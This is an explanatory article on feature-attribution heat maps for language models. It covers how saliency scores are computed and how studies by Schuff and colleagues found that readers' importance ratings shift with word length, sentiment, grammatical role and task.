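# How readers misjudge which highlighted words mattered to a model: anthropomorphic, belief and visual biases

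## What does a word heat map say, and what can a reader add to it?

A word heat map is a text in which colour marks how much each word influenced a machine-learning model's output. Stronger colour means a larger influence. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write that people want such highlights to help them dispute a model's decision, find the cause of an error, or decide whether to follow the model's advice.

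A word heat map shows words that mattered more to a model in a stronger red, but colour isn't the only thing that affects how readers judge a word's importance. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how important a coloured word had been to a model. The ratings shifted with the word's length and sentiment even when the colour was equally strong. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the colours of adjacent words also shifted the ratings.

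Much of the older research on these maps concerns small classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative. The maps are now also used for large language models, which write whole answers. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software library that colours words for both kinds of model. In its demonstration, an emotion classifier labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as "joy", and the map highlights "thrilled" as the main reason. For generated text, the user picks a word of the answer and sees which words of the prompt influenced it.

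Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give auditors a method that works even when a company keeps a model's internals closed. They replace each word of a prompt with closely related words, collect many answers to every version and measure how much the answers change. In one of their requests for legal advice, the darkest words concern the alleged crime, while in another the person's name is dark. An auditor would want to know why, because the name should make no difference. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's complete response, including its reasoning, back to the words of the prompt. It scores words positively if they support the response and negatively if they oppose it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool in which a second language model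 receives the heat map as an image, with a summary of its top scores, and writes a prose explanation.

### From words to scores

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input for its influence on the output. For text, Schuff and colleagues write such a method as a function from Σⁿ to ℝⁿ, where Σ is the set of possible words, so the method takes a text of n words and returns n numbers. Strictly, the parts are tokens, the units into which a language model splits text, and a token can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Interpreto shows whole words by default because fragments are hard to interpret. Each number is a saliency score, and what it measures depends on the method.

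The simplest method deletes or masks a word and records how much the output changes. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive, and returns 0.50 when the review contains neither "great" nor "thanks", 0.90 with "great" alone, 0.80 with "thanks" alone and 0.95 with both. Deleting "great" from the full text lowers the output by 0.15, and deleting "thanks" lowers it by 0.05. These scores add up to 0.20, although the two words together raised the output by 0.45. Each word partly makes up for the other's absence, so deleting them one at a time makes both look weak.

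Shapley values avoid this by considering every order in which the words could arrive. The idea comes from game theory, where it serves to divide the winnings of a team among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on it. SHAP starts from the output one would expect without knowing any of the words, adds the words one by one and averages what each addition changes over all possible orders. As a formula, with f(S) for the output when the model has only the set of words S:

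φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out word i. In the invented review, "great" adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, an average of 0.275. "Thanks" adds 0.30 or 0.05, an average of 0.175. Now the scores add up to the full 0.45. Lundberg and Lee show that only these values meet three conditions: the scores add up in this way, absent words score zero, and a word's score never falls when a change in the model raises its contribution. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation. Ten words already have 1,024 subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

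Gradient methods do without deletion. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the steepness with which the output changes when those numbers change by a tiny amount. It is quick to compute, but the slope at a single point can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although the output at x = 0 would have been 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, begins at a neutral baseline (for text, zeros in place of the words' numbers), moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up the slopes on the way:

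scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the path from x′ to x covered so far. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the total change in the output.

Integrated gradients and SHAP both produce scores that add up to a difference between two outputs, but they can disagree about the same model and input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which both start at zero and move to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credit the result entirely to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally, and the researchers concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that sets of axioms single out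 integrated gradients only once the class of methods and the path have been fixed. A heat map therefore shows influence as one particular method defines it, since there is no single true importance for its colours to show.

People often say that a heat map shows what a model "attends to". Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *VISTA* of how AI systems "perceive and prioritize" information. This everyday language can cause confusion because attention also has a technical meaning. Many language models contain attention weights, numbers that regulate how much information the model draws from each word while processing another. A heat map can show these weights, but gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are different quantities. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving words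 out. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they found that the weights often do not correlate with gradient-based importance, and that quite different weights can often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that this does not disprove the usefulness of attention as an explanation in general. Most of that argument concerned simple classifiers, each with a single attention mechanism.

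### From scores to colours

One of the reviews that Schuff and colleagues showed to their participants reads "Great Service, Thanks Don." It has six parts, counting the comma and full stop, and each part has a saliency score between 0 and 1. The display gives each part a colour in the HSV system, with the hue fixed at red, the value (roughly, brightness) fixed at its maximum and the saturation equal to the score. A score of 0 gives white, 0.25 a pale pink, 0.5 a stronger pink and 1 a pure red. Participants then rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how important one word, here "Don", was to the model. This rating is the word's perceived importance.

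If "Don" scored 0.8 and "Great" scored 0.4, the map would mean that the name influenced the output more than the praise did. That would be odd behaviour in a model that judges reviews, but a major purpose of the maps is to find such behaviour. A reader who goes by the colours will rate "Don" above "Great".

However, a heat map with one hue doesn't show whether "Don" pushed the output towards "positive" or away from it. The strength of a colour also depends on how the scores are calculated and scaled. If a program rescales the invented scores from above so that the strongest word gets 1, "thanks" gets 0.64 by Shapley values and 0.33 by deletion, which makes it a medium pink or a pale one for the same model and text. In the DeltaTrace display, the colours stop getting stronger at 2.5 nats, a unit of log-probability, so all scores beyond that look alike. A score of 2.5 nats corresponds to a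 factor of about twelve in the probability of the response.

The display also adds a difference that is not in the scores, because longer words get more colour. Schuff and colleagues used a font with equally wide letters and coloured a box behind each word, so "Service" gets more than twice as much red as "Don" at the same score.

### Faithful, plausible and understood

A heat map can mislead because its scores are wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model, regardless of how a reader interprets it. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, using cases where they knew the source of the answer. One passage places the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If a model answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, the model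 has used the passage, and an accurate map should highlight the passage. Across five language models, integrated gradients and attention weights did poorly in most settings, and every method became less accurate as passages grew longer.

A plausible explanation convinces people, but it may not be faithful to the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. VISTA's basic calculation produces plausible scores without running the language model. It adds up the vectors of a prompt's words from GloVe, a fixed table of word meanings, and measures how the sum changes when one word is removed. For "The AI system processes natural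 language effectively", it gives "AI" a score of 10.60 and "The" a score of 0.0018. This looks sensible, but the scores would be the same whichever model received the prompt.

Schuff and colleagues stress that people may misread a heat map even when its scores are perfectly faithful to the model. Interpretation is separate enough from faithfulness that they study it with random scores, which reflect no model. Even with these scores, one can test whether a reader understands that a strong red stands for a high score.

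A heat map can also help users make better decisions without reflecting the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking maps and so make better decisions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, or how much an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

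Readers could also misunderstand a faithful highlight. In some models, one component selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so the highlight is faithful by construction. A reader will assume that the prediction depends on what the words mean, but it may depend on where they are. For example, the first component could highlight the beginning of a text for one category and the end for the other. In their work on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict such models' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On film reviews, they succeeded 69% of the time for one model, compared with 50% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the model could have used the pattern, not as proof that it did.

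### What a reader may add

A reader may see a full stop highlighted in bright red and still rate it as unimportant. One possible reason is anthropomorphic bias, the tendency to assume that a model reasons as a person would. People do not judge a review by its punctuation, so the reader discounts the colour. A closely related tendency, belief bias, is to judge a claim by whether it fits one's prior beliefs rather than by the evidence or logic given. Someone convinced that praise decides these cases may rate "Great" as important even when it is highlighted in the palest pink.

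Visual bias is a shift in perceived importance caused by how the display looks, such as the larger red area behind a longer word. Practice may also change readers' ratings. After a hundred examples, they know how strong the reds can get and may rate the same shade differently than they did at the start.

These are possible explanations, and a measured shift in ratings does not show which one caused it. If readers give long words higher ratings, the larger coloured area may be responsible. But long words also tend to carry more meaning than "of" or "the", so readers' beliefs about language could produce the same result.

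"Position" needs similar care because it can mean two things. Word position is a word's place in its sentence. "Don" is the fifth of six parts in its review for every reader. Display index is the place of the whole example in the series a reader works through. Schuff and colleagues shuffled their 150 sentences for each participant, so one person may have seen Don's review third and another 120th. An effect of word position would come from how people look at a sentence. For instance, they might give more weight to its centre, as eye-tracking studies have found for pictures of natural scenes. An effect of display index would suggest practice or perhaps fatigue.

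## How can a misreading be measured when no reading is known to be correct?

A reader who rates a medium-pink word as a 5 out of 7 may have understood the map perfectly or not at all. No rule links shades of red to the seven points of the scale, so another reader could give the same word a 3 with equal justification. Schuff and colleagues get around this by comparing ratings of equally coloured words. If readers go by colour alone, long and short words in the same shade should receive the same ratings on average, and so should words seen early and late in the series. In symbols, with s for a word's saliency score and x for anything else about the word, its sentence or its place in the series:

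P(rating | s, x) = P(rating | s)

If the ratings still depend on x when s is fixed, something besides the colour is shifting them, whatever the correct rating might be.

"Misreading" here means departing from the scores, even if the reader has a sensible reason. For example, comparing a word's colour with the other colours in its sentence is a reasonable way to read a map, but it still counts as a misreading if the resulting judgement differs from the word's score.

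### One word per sentence

For the English review study, Schuff and colleagues randomly selected 150 short sentences from customer reviews in the English Web Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. They presented the maps as explanations of a model that classifies sentiment. Each participant saw all 150 sentences and, for one randomly chosen word in each, answered the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?" The scale ran from "not important at all" to "very important", and participants could add a comment.

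Participants rated only one word in each sentence, because their rating of one word might have influenced their ratings of later ones. This gave fewer ratings per sentence but let the researchers cover more sentences in the same time. They excluded sentences with more than 11 tokens, as well as sentences that contained the same word twice, because the question could then have referred to either occurrence.

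Schuff and colleagues gave participants no practice round because they wanted to see how ratings change as people get used to the maps, including at the very start. They placed three trap items at random in the last two thirds of the series to catch people who clicked through without reading or whose attention had faded. They replaced one of the first 50 crowdworkers, who failed all three. The 50 participants gave 7,500 ratings. The researchers discarded 8 because the word had 20 or more characters and 50 because the answer took a minute or longer, which left 7,442.

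### Why the colours were random

Suppose the maps had come from a well-trained sentiment model. "Great" would usually be deep red, and readers would usually rate it as important. They might be following the colour or their own idea of what matters in a review, and an analyst could hardly tell which.

Schuff and colleagues therefore drew every saliency score at random, evenly between 0 and 1, with new scores for each participant, so the same word could be deep red for one person and almost white for another. Over thousands of ratings, words of praise and full stops get much the same mix of colours, so any remaining difference in their ratings must come from something other than colour. These random maps often make no sense, but Schuff and colleagues point out that a faithful map can also make no sense, because the model's reasoning may not.

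Randomising the colours can identify only some of the causes of participants' ratings. The strength of a word's colour and the colours around it are random, and so is the point at which a participant sees the word, because the researchers shuffled the sentences. If ratings change systematically with one of these, the display or the word's place in the series is the cause. But researchers can't randomly assign a word's length or sentiment. Long words differ from short ones in many ways, and the analysis can adjust only for the differences that the researchers measured, such as a word's frequency and grammatical role.

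### The five data collections

Two more studies in the same paper test whether the results hold in other settings. The German fact-checking study repeats the procedure with German sentences and a model that supposedly checks facts. Its 25 participants came from a pool covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

The integrated-gradients study again uses English text and sentiment, but its scores come from integrated gradients instead of being random. This makes the maps more like those used in practice, but it ties colour to word meaning again. The 60 participants each used three displays: the ordinary heat map, a heat map with adjusted colours, and bar charts. The researchers balanced the order of the displays across participants. They collected 9,000 ratings across the three displays, so only about 3,000 concern the ordinary heat map.

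The other two collections come from the follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. The researchers used 150 Wikipedia sentences, which contain many multi-word phrases such as "New York", and told participants that a model was separating facts from non-facts. The Wikipedia random-score study used random colours. Of the 76 people recruited, 64 passed the three hidden attention checks and were included in the analysis. The Wikipedia SHAP study used colours based on SHAP values for a real language model. The largest value was only 0.405, so the researchers divided all the values by 0.405 to use the full range of reds. All 36 participants in this study passed the attention checks.

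| Data collection | Text and supposed task | Scores | People in the analysis | Ratings before exclusions | F for saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English review study | English reviews, sentiment | Random | 50 | 7,500 | 728.9 |
| German fact-checking study | German sentences, fact checking | Random | 25 | 3,750 | 148.1 |
| Integrated-gradients study | English sentences, sentiment | Integrated gradients | 60 | 9,000 (about 3,000 on the ordinary heat map) | 283.3 |
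| Wikipedia random-score study | Wikipedia sentences, fact checking | Random | 64 | 9,600 | 580.9 |
| Wikipedia SHAP study | Wikipedia sentences, fact checking | SHAP | 36 | 5,400 | 18.9 |

The rating counts for the Wikipedia studies are the number of people times 150. The follow-up needed words with a neighbour on both sides, so it dropped the 11.7% of ratings that were for the first or last word in a sentence. It dropped another 1.8% for other reasons. That should leave about 8,300 ratings for the random-score study, but the paper gives 9,489, and nothing in its description accounts for the difference.

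### From ratings to a hidden scale

Averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but participants may not use the scale that way. Miller (2025), in *Modelling phenology using ordered categorical generalized additive models*, discusses the same problem with Arctic flowers, which pass through ordered stages, from bud to open seed, that need not be equally far apart. Baayen and Divjak (2017) note in *Ordinal GAMMs* that an ordinary regression on 5-point ratings may predict values from 0.5 to 5.1, and the analyst then has to decide more or less arbitrarily where a predicted 3 ends and a 4 begins.

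The ordinal GAMM (generalized additive mixed model) avoids both problems by assuming a hidden, continuous scale behind the ratings. On this scale, each word has an expected value μ for each reader, plus some random variation, since the same reader might not rate the same word identically every time. Cut points divide the scale into seven intervals. If the total falls into the fourth interval, the reader answers 4. The software estimates the cut points from the data along with the model's other parameters, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them.

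The random variation follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal distribution. This gives a simple formula for the probability of each rating r, with αᵣ for the cut point at the upper end of its interval:

P(rating = r) = F(αᵣ − μ) − F(αᵣ₋₁ − μ), where F(z) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

The lowest interval has no lower end and the highest has no upper end.

Next comes the expected value μ, which is a sum with one contribution from each factor:

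μ = constant + f₁(saliency) + f₂(word length) + f₃(display index) + … + participant effects + sentence effects

The regression estimates the shape of each curve f from the data. A straight line would give every additional letter the same effect, while a curve can rise and then level off or fall. A penalty on complicated shapes keeps the curves from fitting noise, and a curve can shrink until it is flat if its factor contributes nothing. A curve's "effective degrees of freedom" measure its complexity, and are about 1 for a straight line, higher for a bendier curve and almost 0 for a flat one. In the English review study, the values are 12.1 for saliency, 1.09 for display index and 0.0005 for word position.

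Schuff and colleagues included curves for eight numerical factors: saliency, display index, word length, sentence length, word frequency, sentiment, word position and the rank of a word's saliency within its sentence. Capitalization and grammatical role have no numerical order, so each of their categories gets a fixed adjustment up or down instead of a curve. They also included a surface for every pair of curves, since length, for instance, might matter more for strong colours than for weak ones. The follow-up left out these surfaces because they made the estimates unstable.

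The participant effects account for personal rating habits, such as giving high ratings to everything. Baayen and Divjak describe the same habit among native speakers of Polish who rated how natural sentences sounded. In the GAMM, each participant has their own shift up or down, and their own slope, because some people react more strongly to colour than others. Each sentence also has its own shift and slope. In the integrated-gradients study, the participant shifts were significant (p < 0.0001), but the sentence shifts were not (p = 0.22). Without the participant effects, the habits of a few generous raters could look like an effect of the words they rated.

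Ratings from one person also tend to resemble each other when given close together in time. Baayen, Vasishth and colleagues (2015), in *The Cave of Shadows*, attribute this to learning, fatigue and fluctuating attention, and recommend GAMMs to handle it. The curve for display index captures the part of this drift that all participants share.

### A shift of 0.3

In the English review study, the six cut points lie at −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. Suppose a word has an expected value of 5.0. A rating of 4 covers the interval from 3.29 to 5.15, so its probability is

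F(5.15 − 5.0) − F(3.29 − 5.0) = F(0.15) − F(−1.71) = 0.537 − 0.153 = 0.384

The same calculation gives 35% for a 5, 13% for a 3 and 9% for a 6. The most likely rating is a 4.

Now suppose that another word has the same colour, but some other property raises its expected value to 5.3. The probability of a 4 falls to 34% and that of a 5 rises to 40%. The most likely rating therefore moves from 4 to 5, although the average rating rises only from 4.41 to 4.56. The most likely rating changes because 5.0 is close to a cut point. If the same shift of 0.3 had started at 5.5, the most likely rating would have been 5 both before and after.

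The odds are a steadier measure. A shift of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a rating of 5 or more by e^0.3, or about 1.35, which here raises the probability from 46% to 54%. The regression assumes that this shift also multiplies the odds of a 6 or more, or of a 2 or more, by 1.35, wherever on the scale it starts. If long sentences only made people avoid the rating 7, for example, the GAMM would represent this poorly, as a small downward shift across the whole scale.

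Only distances on the hidden scale carry information. Adding 10 to every cut point and every expected value would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so one value has to be fixed in advance. The software that Schuff and colleagues used sets the first cut point to −1, according to Wood's manual page, *GAM ordered categorical family*. In the English review study, the interval for a rating of 2 is 2.31 wide and the interval for a 4 is 1.86. In the integrated-gradients study, the widths are 1.95 and 1.30, so crossing the interval for a 2 took a 50% larger shift on the scale than crossing the one for a 4. An analysis that treated ratings as evenly spaced numbers would have missed these differences.

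### Colour matters most

Participants in the English review study did read the colours, since their ratings rise with the saliency score over almost the whole range. The saliency curve has an F value of 728.9, while the other significant curves have F values between 1.6 and 4.4. F compares the size of a curve with the uncertainty in its estimate, so a large F means that the true curve is very unlikely to be flat.

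The curves show how far each factor moves the ratings, which F does not measure. The vertical axis for saliency is marked from 0 to 10 on the hidden scale, while the marks for each of the other significant factors in the same study span no more than 0.8. A shift from 5.0 to 5.8 would raise the average rating by only about 0.4 points out of 7, whereas a word at 0 on the hidden scale would get a 1 or a 2 about four times out of five, and a word at 10 would most likely get a 7.

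Such small shifts can still be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, because thousands of ratings make even a slight but regular difference detectable. Sentence length has an F of only 1.75 but a p of 0.0001, so if it had no effect, a pattern this strong would appear in about one in 10,000 such studies. A significant factor is therefore probably real, but it may be too weak to notice in a single map. It can still matter to someone who compares two words of almost the same colour, or who reads thousands of maps in which longer words always seem slightly more important.

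The F values in the table depend on the number of ratings, how much participants differ and how the scores are spread, as well as on how strongly the colours influenced readers. The low F for the SHAP maps therefore doesn't show that readers nearly ignored the colours. Among the sets of English ratings based on random or real scores, only the single-display part of the integrated-gradients study was smaller than the Wikipedia SHAP study. The SHAP scores were also spread less evenly across the range than random scores are. Saliency was significant in all five collections.

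### How far to trust the ratings

Schuff and colleagues ran 38 tests in the English review study, covering eight curves, two categorical factors and 28 pairs. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about two of them would come out significant by chance even if nothing had any effect. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.0013. Word length, sentence length, display index and saliency rank pass that stricter test, but sentiment (p = 0.0065) does not. Repetition protects against chance findings better than any correction, and word length was significant in all five collections. The repetitions are not fully independent, though, because the same core group of researchers ran all five. Schuff's 2024 dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, brings the work together under the heading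 "Heatmaps Considered Harmful".

The rating question asks what participants *think* was important to the model, so a low rating for a deep red full stop could mean that the participant underestimated the colour or that they saw it accurately and discounted it. More data would not remove this ambiguity. Participants' comments help a little. One participant, who gave a word a 7, wrote that the instructions equate redder with more influential and "that's pretty red", which is the reading the researchers intended. But comments were voluntary, and people do not always know why they chose a number.

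In the random-score studies, each participant also saw each sentence only once, so it is unknown how much a person's rating of the same map would change if they saw it again. A second question in different words might have shown whether "important" meant the same thing to everyone. The answers had no consequences either. Someone who must decide whether to trust a model's advice might look at the colours more carefully than a crowdworker on the hundredth sentence, or might rely more on their own judgement.

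Most participants were crowdworkers without special training. The Wikipedia studies required workers to have at least 5,000 approved tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them an average of $8.95 an hour. These experienced and presumably fast workers may read a heat map differently from an engineer who looks for errors in a model every day. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* therefore calls its study a "proof of existence" for one plausible setting. Schuff and colleagues also recommend repeating the measurement with the intended readers before relying on a heat map.

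## Do readers replace the model's view of a word with their own?

In the English review study, readers rated words of strong praise or complaint as more important than neutral words in the same shade of red. Schuff and colleagues took each word's sentiment from SentiWords, a word list scored from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The estimated curve of rated importance against sentiment is U-shaped, lowest for slightly positive words and rising towards both ends (F = 1.62, p = 0.0065). The colours were random, so they cannot explain the difference.

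The effect is small compared with that of colour, and it is less certain than one would think from its p-value. The regression accounted for differences in how strongly participants reacted to colour, but not to sentiment. A few participants with strong reactions to sentiment could therefore have produced much of the U-shaped curve, and other readers might not show it. Punctuation could also have contributed to the curve, because a full stop has no sentiment and is probably near the bottom of the U. However, the regression adjusted for length, frequency and grammatical role, which should remove most of punctuation's influence.

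### An easier question

The study asked readers how important a word was to the model, which is hard to know. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers partly judged how important the word would be to themselves instead, which is much easier. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, call this attribute substitution, where a person who has to judge one property of a thing instead judges another "which comes more readily to mind".

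Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. In Kahneman's interpretation, the dating question stirred up feelings about the students' love lives, and the students then reported those feelings as their general happiness without noticing that they had done so.

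Judging whether a word is good or bad takes almost no effort. Kahneman describes an experiment in which people moved a lever as soon as a word appeared. They were faster to pull it towards themselves for pleasant words and to push it away for unpleasant ones, although the meaning was irrelevant to the task. In a review, this quick reaction is also a useful guide to which words matter, since "amazing" and "horrible" are much better evidence of the writer's opinion than "room". A reader's own sense of importance therefore follows a U shape, high for very negative and very positive words and low for neutral ones. If it slightly influences their ratings of each word's importance to the model, those ratings will follow a shallower U.

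Readers who know that redder means more influential may still judge a word by how important it seems to them. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology conferences, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. The respondents trusted small samples too much when they guessed, although most of the mathematical psychologists among them could have found the right answers with a quick calculation.

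Another explanation is that emotional words are easier to read. In *How does emotional content affect lexical processing?*, Vinson, Ponari and Vigliocco (2013) analysed 1,313 English words and found that people recognised positive and negative words about 0.7% faster than neutral ones, after adjusting for length, frequency, familiarity and age of learning. If quickly recognised words stand out more, ratings could form a U even if no reader thought about what matters in a review. But in *How does emotional content influence visual word recognition?*, Ferré, Sánchez-Carmona and colleagues (2024) combined 33 studies and found an advantage for positive words but none overall for negative words. That would raise only the positive side of the U, so reading speed is a poor explanation for the negative side.

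Emotional words might still attract readers' attention for reasons unrelated to the task. Fact checking would be a good test, because emotional words rarely help anyone decide whether a statement is a fact. The U-shaped sentiment curve should flatten or disappear if readers replace the model's view with their own judgement of which words matter for the task, but it should remain if emotional words just attract attention. Schuff and colleagues did not examine sentiment in the German study, and the published results of the Wikipedia studies include no sentiment curve. But they have released their data, and the Wikipedia sentences are in English, so anyone could run this test with the same word list and no new participants.

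### What participants wrote

Some participants mentioned their own opinions in the comment field. One rated the full stop in "Room was amazing." a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they were unsure why a full stop would be important. Schuff and colleagues see such comments as support for attribute substitution.

In other comments, participants often put their own opinions aside. One who saw a review consisting only of the word "best" thought that a single word ought to be important, but gave it a 2 because the colour was so light. Another considered "it" meaningless outside the phrase "care of it" but still gave it a 7, reasoning that the AI must be judging the word by itself. Even the participant who doubted the full stop went by colour elsewhere, giving a symbol a 1 because it had no colour.

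The comment about the full stop is also an odd example of attribute substitution, which people are not supposed to notice. This participant saw that the colour conflicted with their own view and explained how they had settled the conflict, which looks more like deliberate doubt. Someone who had really swapped the questions would believe they had answered the right one and would have nothing to report. The comments therefore show that readers sometimes use their own opinions, but they can't show how often readers do so without realising. Schuff and colleagues also selected the published comments as illustrations, so the number of comments expressing each attitude is weak evidence of how common it was.

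*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports what people thought of explanations from an AI system that identifies fake reviews. Participants often linked the AI's reasoning to the review itself instead of treating the two separately. This suggests that people who look for signs of a fake in the text and for the AI's reasons at the same time can easily mistake their own findings for the AI's.

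### Numbers, dates and capital letters

If readers' own views influence their ratings, the words they favour should change with the task. The German fact-checking study offers some evidence for this. Grammatical role (F = 2.57, p < 0.0001) and capitalisation (F = 7.62, p = 0.0005) affected ratings in that study, but neither had a significant effect in the English review study.

Schuff and colleagues compared each grammatical role with punctuation. Expressions of time such as "today" had the highest estimate, 1.70 on the hidden scale, followed by numbers such as "one" at 1.39. Both shifts are much larger than the one for sentiment. Suppose a comma has an expected value of 3.1 on this scale, in the middle of the interval for a rating of 4. With the German study's cut points, it has a 34% chance of being rated 5 or higher. A time expression highlighted in the same shade would have an expected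 value of 4.8 and a 74% chance.

The researchers' explanation is that times, numbers and embedded clauses matter more for deciding whether something is true than for deciding whether a review is positive. This is plausible for times and numbers, since a wrong date can make a sentence false. It is less convincing for clauses. Relative clauses have an estimate of 1.36, while other clauses that modify a noun have the lowest, −1.22, and it is hard to see why a fact checker would treat them so differently. Many of these estimates are also uncertain. Correcting for the 33 comparisons with punctuation leaves only numbers significant, with time expressions narrowly missing the threshold.

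The effect of capital letters is harder to interpret. Words with a capital first letter were 0.41 higher on the hidden scale than lower-case words. German capitalises all nouns, so readers may have given more weight to the people, places and things that a statement is about. But capitals may also simply be more noticeable. The estimate for words entirely in capitals was 1.91, with a 95% range from almost 0 to about 3.8, so the size of that effect is largely unknown.

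The German study changed the language and the task at the same time, and either could have made grammar matter. The other data collections help to separate them:

| Data collection | Supposed task | Sentiment | Grammatical role | Capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English review study | Sentiment | p = 0.0065 | p = 0.24 | p = 0.16 |
| Integrated-gradients study, ordinary heat map | Sentiment | p = 0.063 | p = 0.34 | p = 0.43 |
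| German fact-checking study | Fact checking | Not examined | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.0005 |
| Wikipedia random-score study | Fact checking | No published result | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.042 |
| Wikipedia SHAP study | Fact checking | No published result | Unclear | p = 0.71 |

Grammatical role also mattered in English when the supposed task was fact checking, so the German language is an unlikely cause. The task is a more likely cause, though Wikipedia sentences differ from short reviews in many other ways. The Wikipedia test covers all roles together, so it does not show whether numbers and times ranked highest again.

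*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* reports that the effects of capitalisation and grammatical role also appeared with SHAP values, but its statistics give p = 0.71 for capitalisation. The figures for grammatical role seem to belong to a different line of the statistics. They include an F of 8,468 and 36 reference degrees of freedom. The study had 36 participants, so 36 degrees of freedom would fit a participant effect. Grammatical role may have mattered in this study, but these figures are not evidence that it did.

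### When the colours make sense

The integrated-gradients study is the only published attempt to repeat the sentiment result. Its colours came from a working sentiment classifier, and the effect of sentiment on the ordinary heat map was not significant (F = 0.47, p = 0.063). The estimated curve was simpler, with 1.08 effective degrees of freedom instead of 2.13, which suggests a shape more like a slope than a U. However, the penalty on complicated shapes can also flatten a weak U.

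One possible reason is the smaller number of ratings, about 3,000 compared with 7,442. F grows roughly in proportion to the number of ratings, so an effect of the same strength would have produced an F of about 0.65, not far above the observed 0.47. Nobody has tested whether the curves in the two studies differ, and a p-value just below 0.05 in one study and just above it in another would not show that they do.

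The colours may also have hidden the effect. A sentiment classifier tends to make words like "amazing" red, so the regression can separate the effect of a word's colour from that of its sentiment only through exceptions, such as a pale "amazing" or a bright red "the". These exceptions are rarer than with random colours, so readers could be substituting their own judgement just as often, even if less of it shows up in the sentiment curve.

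Or perhaps readers use their own judgement only when the colours look senseless. They repeatedly saw red full stops and pale words of praise with random scores, but had less reason to object to the colours from integrated gradients. If so, the U would come mostly from random maps, and readers of ordinary maps would be less affected.

The English review study allows two rough checks of this idea. If readers mainly discounted strong colours on unlikely words, the gap between emotional and neutral words should be wider for deep reds than for pale pinks. The test for this was inconclusive (p = 0.08). If readers gradually came to trust the maps less, sentiment should have mattered more towards the end of the series, but the researchers found no clear sign of this (p = 0.17). Readers may, however, have become suspicious within the first few sentences.

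The same integrated-gradients study also found a significant sentiment effect with adjusted colours (p = 0.002), but this is not a clean replication because the researchers had adjusted the colours partly according to the words' sentiment. With bar charts, the result was borderline (p = 0.051). The sentiment effect seems plausible, but the evidence comes from one study.

### Bias or reasonable doubt?

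A reader who gives a red full stop a 3 may be making a sensible guess. The question was how important the word was to the model, and the colour is only one piece of evidence about that. Another is what the reader knows about language and about models. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average, where w is the reader's trust in the map:

estimate = w × shown score + (1 − w) × expected score

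Suppose a map gives both "amazing" and the full stop a score of 0.9, while the reader expected 0.8 for the word and 0.1 for the full stop. With w = 0.5, the reader's estimates are 0.85 and 0.5. The reader rates the two differently despite seeing both colours correctly.

The best value of w depends on how accurate the map is. If the map's typical error is σ, the typical error of the reader's expectations is τ, and the two are independent, the weight that makes the combined error smallest is

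w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If both are equally accurate, w is 0.5. If the map is perfect, σ is 0 and w is 1, so the reader should ignore their expectations.

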